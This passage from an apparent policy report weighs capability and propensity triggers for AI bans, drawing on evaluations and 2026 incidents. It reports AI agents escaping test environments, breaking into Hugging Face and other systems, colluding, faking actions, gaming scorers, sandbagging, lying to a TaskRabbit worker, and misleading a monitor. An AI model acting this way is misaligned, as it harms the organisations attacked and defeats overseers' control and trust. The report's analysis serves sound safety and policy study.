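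Summerfield and colleagues give persuasive examples. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 had lied to a worker on the website TaskRabbit, claiming to be blind so that the worker would solve a visual puzzle for it. Many retellings left out that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had done the browsing. A widely cited study of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, instructed models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions. The models did so, but models that simply follow instructions would also do this. In the blackmail study, the researchers wrote the story so that blackmail was the model's only way to reach its goal. Summerfield and colleagues suggested testing the same conflicts in a harmless story. A model's wavering over a shutdown command is less alarming if it also wavers when two instructions favour different desserts.

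These objections count heavily against using the early tests to estimate how often a model will scheme, but less against using them to show that it can. The sandbagging study is good evidence that a model can hide knowledge from an examiner, which is what a drafter worried about that ability needs to know. A result from an artificial set-up can still be relevant. If real users sometimes give agents impossible tasks and tell them to succeed at any cost, a test that does the same is realistic for those users, although it overstates the danger to everyone else.

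### The same model with a different belief

A later experiment met several of these criticisms by comparing a model with itself. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked whether training teaches models to pursue high scores from their grader, the automated process that scores their answers, even against their developers' wishes. This is hard to tell from a model's behavior, because a model that pursues high scores and a model that follows its developers' wishes behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

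The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, took versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version further on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and company leaders who preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed this. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

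| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was about equally able to break the promise and finish the task under either belief, but its rate of dishonesty changed almost tenfold depending on what it had learned about the grader. More training had also widened the gap in dishonesty between the two beliefs from 16 percentage points to 78.

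These versions never reached the public, and safety training might have reduced the effect. The invented documents also drew attention to honesty, which seems to have lowered the rates overall. The comparison still makes it hard to say that a model has a single propensity. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a specified range of situations, and a legal limit on propensity would also have to specify the situations it covers.

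### Estimating frequency from real conversations

The most direct way to choose realistic situations is to take them from real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes removing an old model's last reply from past conversations and having a new model write a replacement. Graders then count the undesirable replies. OpenAI tried this on about 1.3 million conversations. Before releasing GPT-5.4, it recorded predictions for 20 kinds of bad behaviour, which it later checked against real traffic.

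Across several models, the typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be predicted as 15 or about 7. The worst errors were around tenfold. The method also largely solves the problem of models recognising tests. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with nearly all items in traditional evaluations.

This method is good enough for comparing two models' everyday faults, such as claiming to have done work they haven't, but not for assessing the risk of catastrophes. OpenAI says it cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. On a service handling a billion messages a day, a behaviour just below that limit could occur nearly 5,000 times a day. Past conversations also cannot include situations that arise only because a new model is more capable or has new tools.

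### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software. It had turned off some of their safeguards and thought it had cut them off from the internet. Without any human telling them to, the models got out and then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol.

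The agents were mostly trying to pass the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Many agents had already found a way to produce the required answer by cheating, but expected the automatic scorer to check how they got it. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how to fool the scorer. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the attack could not improve their scores.

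*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the records and found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had communicated with each other, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Of the 533 active at its height, more than 90% joined quickly, although they acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Some others refused. About 7% of the evaluated transcripts contained small-scale fakery, in which an agent appeared to take one action while taking another. The agents said they were trying to fool the scorer, but the same records would also have misled a human reader.

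Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and disclosed on 30 July that it had found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. It later found a fourth. In each, the company had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* puts the wider total at 44 documented cases in which developers' agents acted against users' intentions, left test environments or faked results. According to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), the OpenAI incident also prompted a House bill whose triggers include conduct such as concealing capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting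 its safety framework.

In July, Anthropic said that its models seemed to believe their targets were simulated. In September, it withdrew that explanation as too generous. It instead found biased reasoning, in which a model read the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and recklessness in pursuit of the task. Claude Mythos 5 kept asserting that it was in a simulation despite strong signs that it wasn't. When researchers replayed the incident with clearer signs, it continued attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission. It went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

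Anthropic found no attempt to conceal anything and no goal beyond the assigned exercise, which partly supports Summerfield and colleagues' caution about reading hidden plans into bad behaviour. But Mythos 5's reasoning misled one of Anthropic's automated monitors. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when its input included the model's claims about a simulation, and about 50% when researchers removed them. A law that defines deception by intent would probably not cover this case, while one that defines it by effect would cover both this case and many honest mistakes.

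### What the tests had and had not predicted

Capability tests had already indicated that models could carry out this kind of attack. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) cites several independent benchmarks on which frontier models had found previously unknown flaws in real software and broken into realistic networks. It treats the models' choice to attack as a separate matter from their ability to do so.

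The warning was imperfect. On 9 July, two days before the agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI published its assessment of GPT-5.6. It rated the models' cyber capability "High" rather than "Critical", the top level, partly because they had failed to carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets by themselves. The assessment did not cover the research model behind most of the attack. It also concerned models working alone, whereas Wijk and colleagues found that agents pooling their work achieved things that even a long-running single agent probably could not have.

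Testers had also seen signs of the propensity. OpenAI's July assessment noted that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely, and METR had detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same software. Both findings suggested that the model would break rules to finish a task. Neither measured how often it would break into another company. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies. An OpenAI team had noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in July did not understand what this meant.

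Anthropic's pre-release tests had not predicted any of its incidents. The company had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real. After the incidents, it built simulations of such situations. The table shows how often each model took at least one severely harmful action in a hacking exercise, and how often it tried to break out of its test environment during other technical work.

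| Model | Severely harmful action | Attempted breakout |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as the most capable of its models in these comparisons, yet it took severely harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5 and never attempted a breakout. Sonnet 4.6 attempted the most breakouts but was among the less harmful models in the hacking exercise. A model's capability would have been a poor guide to how often it acted harmfully or attempted a breakout, and neither behavior would have been a good guide to the other.

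The percentages are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use. An automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and whenever the models took severely harmful actions, they had correctly described the situation as fake in some way. By contrast, only six of 141,006 real runs, or about 1 in 23,500, were involved in the three incidents that Anthropic first disclosed. The rate is low partly because the models showed restraint and partly because few runs had both a live connection and a reason to misuse it. A tester who picked 1,000 of the runs at random would have had a 96% chance of seeing no incident.

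### The case for using capability anyway

A ban that covered only systems likely to do harm, and not those merely capable of it, would depend on a propensity that can change quickly. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in the test behind the July incident could drop more than a hundredfold when it added the instructions and software that customers normally get. That is reassuring about the product, but someone who stole the model could run it without either.

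Retraining can have a similar effect. To test whether models were willing to carry out the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic built a simplified version that required little skill. None of the eight production models carried it out, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its tests did in 38% of runs. A regulator who had approved Opus 4.8 for its good conduct would have learned very little about how it could behave after someone else retrained it.

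Rare behaviour is also very hard to rule out. If a model commits no bad acts in 1,000 independent trials, the tester can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 0.3%, because a model with that rate would pass all 1,000 trials 5% of the time (0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05). A rate of 0.3% would mean about 3,000 attempts in a million opportunities, and 1,500 successes if half of the attempts succeed. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean trials, so showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million clean trials.

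Even 3 million clean trials would not be enough if the model behaved better in tests than in deployment, or if the trials were not independent. The agents in the July incident influenced one another, which is why hundreds joined within a short time. Over a million opportunities, a propensity of one in a thousand could mean 1,000 scattered attempts or a single attack with 1,000 participants. The single attack is more likely to be catastrophic, and testing agents one at a time would not reveal it.

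METR warned that it might become more worried if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. Højmark and colleagues make the related point that a model that seeks its grader's approval may score very well on tests of alignment.

Capability tests can miss an ability, as the replication studies showed. But an ability that testers have demonstrated remains when someone rewrites the instructions, and a regulator can prove it with a few successes, whereas proving good behaviour requires evidence about every situation the system might meet. This difference is a strong argument for a capability trigger where the ability is rare and very damaging, such as breaking into well-defended networks without help. It does not justify a ban on the ability to deceive, which nearly every model has. A drafter could instead forbid deceptive conduct,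 such as falsifying records that overseers rely on, or target the narrower skill of evading a specified kind of monitoring.

### How the EU's Code treats propensity

European regulators already ask developers to consider all three factors. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) sets out measures that developers can adopt to show that they comply with the AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the code's safety chapter requires providers of the most advanced models to always assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. For each risk, they must examine the model's propensities and "affordances" as well as its capabilities. Affordances are roughly what this section has called opportunities, such as the tools a model can use and the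 people who can reach it.

According to the law firm BCLP, the Code's appendix lists capabilities such as offensive cyber skills and the ability to evade human oversight, and propensities such as lawlessness and misalignment with human intent. The Code thus distinguishes the ability to evade oversight from the inclination to do so. A ban on systems with the "capacity to deceive" would not make this distinction. Under the Code, developers must define their risk levels in terms of capabilities, but may also include propensities.

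## Estimating how much beneficial use a prohibition would stop

Most people who would use a forbidden capability want it for ordinary work, and a prohibition takes it away from them too. The over-inclusion rate does not measure this loss, because it is the same whether the harmless systems a rule covers are useless or help run hospitals. A drafter therefore needs a separate estimate of the benefits a rule would stop.

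The estimate starts with a list of the useful tasks that depend on the capability. For each task, the drafter asks how well people could do it with the best system the rule still allows, and counts only the difference:

Yearly loss = sum over all tasks of (value with the covered system − value with the best permitted alternative)

The table below gives illustrative figures, in millions of dollars a year, for a ban on models that can find serious software flaws by themselves.

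| Task | With the covered system | With the best permitted alternative | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in old open-source code | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Writing patches for known flaws | 80 | 70 | 10 |
| Sorting incoming bug reports | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Total | 210 | 140 | 70 |

The covered system is worth $210 million in this example, but the ban costs $70 million. Opponents of a ban often cite something like the system's total value. When Sanders and Casar announced their bill, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, objected that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. ITIF (2026) did not separate the benefits that need a forbidden system from those that a permitted one could provide. Supporters can make the opposite mistake by assuming that a narrow tool will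 appear for every useful task. A tool that nobody has built should count for little. The list of beneficial uses will also be incomplete, since people find many uses for a technology only after they have it.

### The same skill in attack and defence

Cyber capability is the hardest case because finding a flaw is the same act for an attacker and a defender. Defenders also often write exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) to prove that the flaw is real. The two uses differ in who acts first, and only the defender can patch the software.

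Suppose that without AI a maintainer needs 100 days to find a certain flaw, users need another 60 days to receive and install the patch, and an attacker needs 200 days to find the flaw and write an exploit. A new model then lets both the maintainer and the attacker work ten times as fast, but users still need 60 days to receive and install the patch.

| Who has the model | Patch installed | Exploit ready | Who is first |
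|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Day 160 | Day 200 | Defender, by 40 days |
| Both sides from the start | Day 70 | Day 20 | Attacker, by 50 days |
| Defender from the start, attacker from day 90 | Day 70 | Day 110 | Defender, by 40 days |
| Attacker only | Day 160 | Day 20 | Attacker, by 140 days |

The first row shows the result of a ban that everyone obeyed, and the last row, the worst of the four, shows the result of a ban that attackers could evade, perhaps by using a foreign model. The numbers are invented, but they show why a drafter has to estimate how many attackers would keep the capability after honest users lost it.

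Real figures suggest that patching is the slow part. In the August 2025 final of a competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, automated systems found 54 of 70 planted flaws and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and Firefox's maker, Mozilla, rated 14 of them high severity. Mozilla then fixed 271 flaws found with Claude Mythos Preview in a single release in April, but few projects have Mozilla's staff. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview that month, it said that more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. Many of those flaws had been found only weeks earlier, so the figure reflects the speed of discovery more than the share that would stay unpatched.

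Anthropic responded with a restricted-access programme, Project Glasswing, which gave the model to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, along with up to $100 million in usage credits. In February, OpenAI had started Trusted Access for Cyber, which verifies users' identities. Both programmes aim for the third row of the table. But the defenders' head start ends when a competitor releases a similar model, and it does little for a hospital whose equipment goes unpatched for years. Patches can also help attackers, who compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed.

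The evidence on attacks is less clear. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to do 80% to 90% of the work in attacks on about 30 organisations, a few of which succeeded. Amazon reported in February 2026 that a criminal with limited skills had used commercial AI to get into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. That attacker relied on weak passwords and exposed login pages and found no new flaws. A ban on models that find unknown flaws would not have stopped this campaign, but it would have deprived Mozilla of a valuable tool.

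### How the Wassenaar Arrangement covered the defenders

Governments have tried to regulate hacking tools by what the tools can do. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries, coordinates export controls on weapons and on goods with both civilian and military uses. Hinck (2018) recounts in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* that the Arab Spring had revealed that repressive governments were spying on dissidents with software bought from Western companies. In 2013, Britain and France persuaded the group to add "intrusion software" to its lists.

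The definition of intrusion software covered software that was specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat protective measures, and that also extracted data or altered the normal running of a program so that it would carry out instructions from outside. The members controlled the software and equipment used to create, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not intrusion software itself. This was meant to catch the companies that sell spyware kits to police forces, while sparing anyone who just had a piece of malicious code on a computer.

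Security researchers objected that their own work fitted the description. Just Security warned that regulators would struggle to cover spyware such as FinFisher without also covering information about software flaws, or automatic updaters. In May 2015, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that made the problem worse. It had no exception for research. According to Hinck, exporters would have needed licences for commercial penetration-testing products, which companies use to attack their own networks, and potentially for any exploit sent abroad or shared with a foreign national. The Register's *Infosec controls relaxed a little after latest Wassenaar meeting* (2017) gives Metasploit, a widely used testing tool, as an example of what a broad reading would have covered. The security companies Symantec and FireEye pointed out that ordinary protective software also hooks into other programs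 and changes how they run.

According to Learn Export Compliance, many public commenters predicted that the rule would deter "white hat" research, in which people look for flaws to get them fixed. There was some evidence for this outside the United States. In 2015, Hewlett-Packard withdrew from Mobile Pwn2Own, a contest in Tokyo where researchers attack phones and report the flaws to the manufacturers, because the controls were difficult to comply with.

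The Commerce Department withdrew its draft. American negotiators failed to change the international text in 2016 but succeeded in December 2017. According to Hinck, the main revisions narrowed the software control from anything designed to operate or communicate with intrusion software to programs specially designed for its "command and control". They also exempted updates authorised by a system's owner, and the transfer of technology for disclosing vulnerabilities or responding to cyber incidents. Katie Moussouris, a security researcher who advised the American delegation, wrote in The Hill that the aim was to prevent unintended consequences, especially disruption to internet defences. The White House's cybersecurity coordinator welcomed the result, according to CyberScoop. But Hinck thought the definition might still cover legitimate tools used for other purposes.

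The American rule that eventually followed took effect in 2022. It restricts exports intended for malicious use and exports to certain governments, and broadly allows legitimate security work. Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls* calls the controls complex, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security had to explain them in a long question-and-answer document, *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022).

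Repairing the international text took four years, and bringing a workable American version into force took about nine. Meanwhile, the control did little for dissidents. The EU had adopted it in 2015, but Hinck notes that revelations about European companies selling surveillance kits to Middle Eastern dictators continued. The episode probably understates the danger for AI, because Wassenaar only required exporters to get a licence, whereas a prohibition with the same wording would have made the research a crime.

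### Biology and false refusals

In biology, narrow systems can do much of the useful work. Researchers at the University of Washington used computers, but no general-purpose chatbot, to design the central component of a COVID-19 vaccine that South Korea approved in 2022. ESM3, a protein-design model released in 2024, took about 10^24 operations to train, a tenth of the amount that would trigger the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill. A rule aimed at large general models could therefore leave much protein design unrestricted.

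A narrow system may still be dangerous, however. EVEscape, which researchers at Harvard and Oxford published in 2023, predicts which mutations would help a virus escape people's antibodies. Vaccine designers want these predictions so they can prepare for the next variant, but someone trying to defeat a vaccine would want them too. Exempting narrow tools from a prohibition therefore preserves some beneficial use but may leave some of the danger in place.

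Filters on general models give a rough measure of what legitimate users lose when a developer blocks dangerous requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) tested filters that Anthropic built to block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. The filters raised the share of real conversations refused by 0.38 percentage points, a change that was not statistically significant. Anthropic reported in 2026 that a later version refused 0.05% of traffic.

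A refusal rate of 0.05% is small as an average over all users, but the rate could be much higher for some groups. If one conversation in 1,000 came from a working biologist and every refusal fell on that group, half of their conversations would be refused. The true figure is surely lower, since some refusals are correct and some fall on other people. In the novice study by Zhang and colleagues, most participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information, which suggests that filters at the time were quite permissive. Developers seldom publish the refusal rate among verified scientists, so a regulator should ask them for it.

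### The breadth of a ban on superintelligence

A list of tasks is much harder to write for the first limb of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which covers performance in general. As Roll Call explains, "superintelligence" usually means AI that surpasses artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could equal human reasoning. The ban in Sanders and Casar's first summary covered both, because a system only had to match human performance. On the day the summary appeared, OpenAI released Astra, which the company's president, Greg Brockman, said might qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If the summary had been law, that release might have been illegal.

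Sanders described a much smaller target in a post that Axios quotes: a mind "smarter than any human" that operates independently, beyond people's control. The bill as introduced falls between the two. It covers systems that beat humans at most tasks, so its reach depends heavily on which humans the regulator uses for comparison. A model that beats the average adult at 80 of 100 office tasks, but the best specialist at only 20, would be illegal only if "human" means the average adult. The choice of tasks matters as much, because adding 70 physical or social tasks that the model does badly would lower its share against the average adult from 80% to 47%. A chess program or a protein model would be legal on any reading, since each is superhuman in only one field.

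The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency, opposed the bill the day it was announced. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) called a permanent, unilateral ban on all research into superhuman AI too broad, and thought the proposal was naive about how hard benchmarking is. He could accept a temporary pause, even one lasting years.

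The bill's ban on "precursor" characteristics may reach further than the limb. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that a precursor is any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and that the bill lists six. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that has even one. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and another concerns getting around restrictions to hack into computers. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models can do both. If they are right, their bill would outlaw the leading models now, whatever a regulator decided about human performance. Reason adds that criminal penalties would apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones, which gives a cautious company reason to avoid any system that might be covered.

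Supporters see this breadth as intentional. Casar wanted Congress to ban "AI systems too powerful to control", according to a statement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, and a British supporter of a similar ban, quoted by Pinsent Masons, compared superintelligence to a rogue power inside the country's data centres. On this view, a system that outperforms people at most things also outperforms them at planning, persuasion and hacking, so the same abilities make it useful and dangerous. They think that allowing the system only for a permitted purpose would not help, because it might not keep to that purpose. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed the bill in a personal capacity, told Cappelletti that an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. Someone who believes that will not count the lost medical research against the ban, because they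 expect that without the ban nobody would be alive to benefit from it.

The argument is valid if control becomes impossible once a system overtakes people in most tasks, but the evidence for this is incomplete. The break-ins of July 2026 showed that developers can lose control of systems they already have, not that control fails at that particular level. It might fail earlier, in a system that is excellent at hacking and mediocre at everything else, or it might hold for some time afterwards. Nobody has found that the risk changes sharply at human performance, though it is a natural place to draw a line because everybody roughly understands it.

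### Ways to narrow the rule

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 counts all toxic chemicals and their precursors as chemical weapons, except those intended for permitted purposes such as industry, medicine and protection, "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. It allows a factory to make ballpoint ink with thiodiglycol, which is also an ingredient of mustard gas. The criterion also covers chemicals invented after the treaty was signed, which a fixed list cannot do.

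Intentions are hard to prove, so inspectors rely heavily on the words about types and quantities. They can ask why an ink factory needs so much thiodiglycol. There is no such clue with an AI model, because the same copy can repair one network and attack another. Users can also lie. The Chinese group that attacked 30 organisations got Claude's help partly by claiming to work for a security company doing defensive tests. A developer that runs the model on its own computers could ask for better evidence, such as proof that the user controls the network under test, but it can't do this once anyone can download the model.

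Licensing checks who the user is rather than what the use is for. Anthropic already does something similar when it reserves Mythos 5.2 for vetted organisations. Vetting is easier for large companies, which have compliance departments, than for the volunteers who maintain much of the open-source code that everybody depends on. Some of these volunteers are anonymous or live in countries that a licensing office would distrust. Vetted users can also have their accounts stolen. If a licensing scheme admits the defenders responsible for 60% of the value in a task, the estimate of the loss should still include the other 40%.

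A legislature could instead forbid release and let research continue. Scientists could then study the capability and build defences, and regulators could examine a real system. But a ban on release would not have covered the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI had never released. Thieves can also steal an unreleased model. According to Reason, the Sanders–Casar bill covers internal deployment. That closes this gap but also stops the research.

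Developers might also remove the capability from general models and leave it in specialised ones. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text about dangerous biology out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models still lacked this knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training on such text, and the filtering did not noticeably harm their other abilities. They could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so a model that can search the web would regain some of what was filtered out. Filtering also works better for removing knowledge than for removing skills. Anthropic said that it had not specifically trained Mythos Preview to attack software, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding and reasoning. A developer who removed it would probably also have to give up some coding ability, and with it much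 of the benefit that the exemption was meant to preserve.

Marcus prefers wording by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. It would let developers continue with narrow tools, and with systems well below the frontier in software development, cyber skills and autonomy. They could build systems with more combined intelligence, generality and autonomy only after showing an independent authority, "with high assurance", that alignment, control and oversight were sufficient. This turns a red line into a capability threshold and gives companies a reason to invest in safety research. However, the proof it requires may not exist yet. Brundage and colleagues considered the two highest levels of audit assurance infeasible in 2026. If the authority required either level, the threshold would work as a ban until auditing improved.

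## Checking for catastrophic harm that no listed capability precedes

A list of forbidden capabilities may leave out whatever causes the next catastrophe. Drafters who look for gaps by rereading the list will mostly think of harms it already suggests, so they should start by writing down events that would meet the rule's severity threshold. For each event, they should ask whether any listed capability would have triggered the prohibition before the damage began.

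Suppose that a hospital group lets a mediocre model set drug doses, an update introduces an error, and 200 patients die. The model could not hack, copy itself or help design a weapon, so nothing on the IDAIS list would have prevented the deaths. To estimate how much a rule misses, its drafter can list possible catastrophes and weight each by its probability. If, for example, the yearly probability is 0.3% for weapons attacks, 0.2% for cyberattacks, 0.1% for hospital failures and 0.2% for crashes caused by trading systems, the total is 0.8%. If the triggers would fire before the harm only for weapons and cyberattacks, the rule misses the other 0.3%, an under-inclusion rate of 0.3/0.8, or about 38%. Real probabilities would be little better than guesses, but the exercise at least produces a list of what the rule misses.

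A trigger can cover a harm by accident. Nearly every chatbot can deceive, so a ban on systems with that ability would prevent most harms that chatbots do, but this protection would disappear as soon as the drafter narrowed the trigger. The better test is whether the trigger would apply to a system that had only the abilities the harm requires.

Companies tend to start from a capability and look for a path to harm. Under OpenAI's framework, as Stelling and colleagues quote it, the company tracks a capability only if someone can identify a plausible path from it to severe harm, and an internal group approves the threat models. The list therefore leaves out any capability whose path to severe harm nobody at the company has thought of.

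### What the incident records contain

According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Human editors review the reports of harm and near-harm submitted to the database. The OECD's monitor, which automatically collects news stories in several languages, peaked at 435 incidents in January 2026 and averaged 326 a month over six months. That average is roughly eleven times the database's monthly rate in 2025, so the count depends heavily on who is counting and how.

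*RiskNet* (2026), another dataset built from news reports, sorts incidents by type. The largest group, at 19.8%, is a problem for capability-triggered prohibitions because those systems did harm through a lack of capability or robustness. Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm make up 18.2%, fraud and targeted manipulation 11.8%, and false or misleading information 11.1%.

Company safety frameworks cover a narrower range. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyber skills and autonomous behaviour, and only a minority add risks such as large-scale discrimination or child sexual exploitation. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) calculates that OpenAI's framework gives low priority to evaluating 21 of the 24 risk categories in a widely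 used MIT list. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) recommend a broader list, with thresholds in eight areas, including manipulation, toxicity, discrimination and socioeconomic disruption.

No published study seems to have matched recorded incidents with the categories in these frameworks. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 incidents with the risks that companies disclose to American investors, which leaves out private developers such as OpenAI. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) compares 869 incidents with risks that developers report. RiskNet's six most common incident types, which account for 76% of its incidents, allow a rough comparison. Only one of the six, cyberattacks and weapons, clearly matches what most frameworks cover. The other five make up 58% of all RiskNet incidents. This comparison estimates how often the frameworks miss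 a harm but doesn't measure how severe the missed harms are.

### Modest capabilities at great scale

Around the start of 2026, thousands of people used the image generator in Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to create sexual images of real people, including children, without their consent. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) puts the peak at about 6,700 images an hour. Software for making such images had existed for years, but a very large audience could now make them by typing a request. The British regulator Ofcom and the European Commission opened investigations, according to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, a record of an expert meeting held in London in December 2025.

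Harm from conversation is harder to establish. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports that a mother is suing OpenAI, alleging that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued the company on 14 October 2026 and that private plaintiffs filed five more complaints that week. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the plaintiffs, announced three suits, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. These are allegations, and the number of lawsuits is weak evidence of how often chatbots cause such deaths.

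Gomez and colleagues cite an OpenAI estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Many of them would have been unwell without the chatbot, and it may have helped some. Gomez and colleagues think no one can tell from a single conversation whether the harm would have happened anyway. To find out, researchers would have to compare groups of users, and the developers hold most of the data.

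The capability behind these cases is holding a long, sympathetic conversation. Several companies added manipulation to their frameworks in 2025, but a manipulation trigger that tests whether a chatbot can change people's minds could easily miss the problem, because a chatbot that agrees with a despairing user may be doing very little persuading.

### Ordinary systems in critical roles

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after simple flight software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. The software was not AI in the modern sense and could do almost nothing else. It was dangerous because Boeing had let it move the tail based on readings from a single sensor. In July 2024, a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, which grounded flights and disrupted hospitals.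 No test of general ability would have singled out either program.

Users can also give a system a critical role on their own. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. If they are right, a more capable model might have given safer advice or sent her to a doctor. A prohibition on strong medical ability could leave people with weaker systems and so make this kind of harm more likely.

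### Interactions, combinations and omissions

On 6 May 2010, automated trading programs reacting to one another's sales helped drive the Dow Jones share index down by about 9% before it recovered most of the loss. Testing each program alone would not have revealed the danger, because it came from their interaction.

There is less evidence about modern AI agents. Gomez and colleagues describe a near miss at Moltbook, a social network for agents, where security researchers got into an exposed database in under three minutes. They found about 1.5 million authentication tokens, the digital keys that let a program act for an account. An attacker could have used them to control many agents at once. The cause was ordinary bad security, and nothing catastrophic followed, but the incident suggests how one weakness could affect many systems together. Cooperation can also make agents more capable. Newman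 and colleagues cite a study in which a team of agents scored 4.3 times as high as a single agent on a test of finding software vulnerabilities. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 also pooled their work, although a cyber trigger could have covered them.

Tools that seem harmless separately can be dangerous in combination. In 2022, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug-discovery company, took software designed to propose new molecules while avoiding those it predicted to be toxic, and changed it to favour toxic ones. Within six hours it had proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. Other common software can suggest how to make a given molecule. Someone would still need the ingredients, the skill and a laboratory, but a rule that tests each tool separately would miss how much the tools could help that person when used together. A test of the combined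 system might well set off a weapons trigger.

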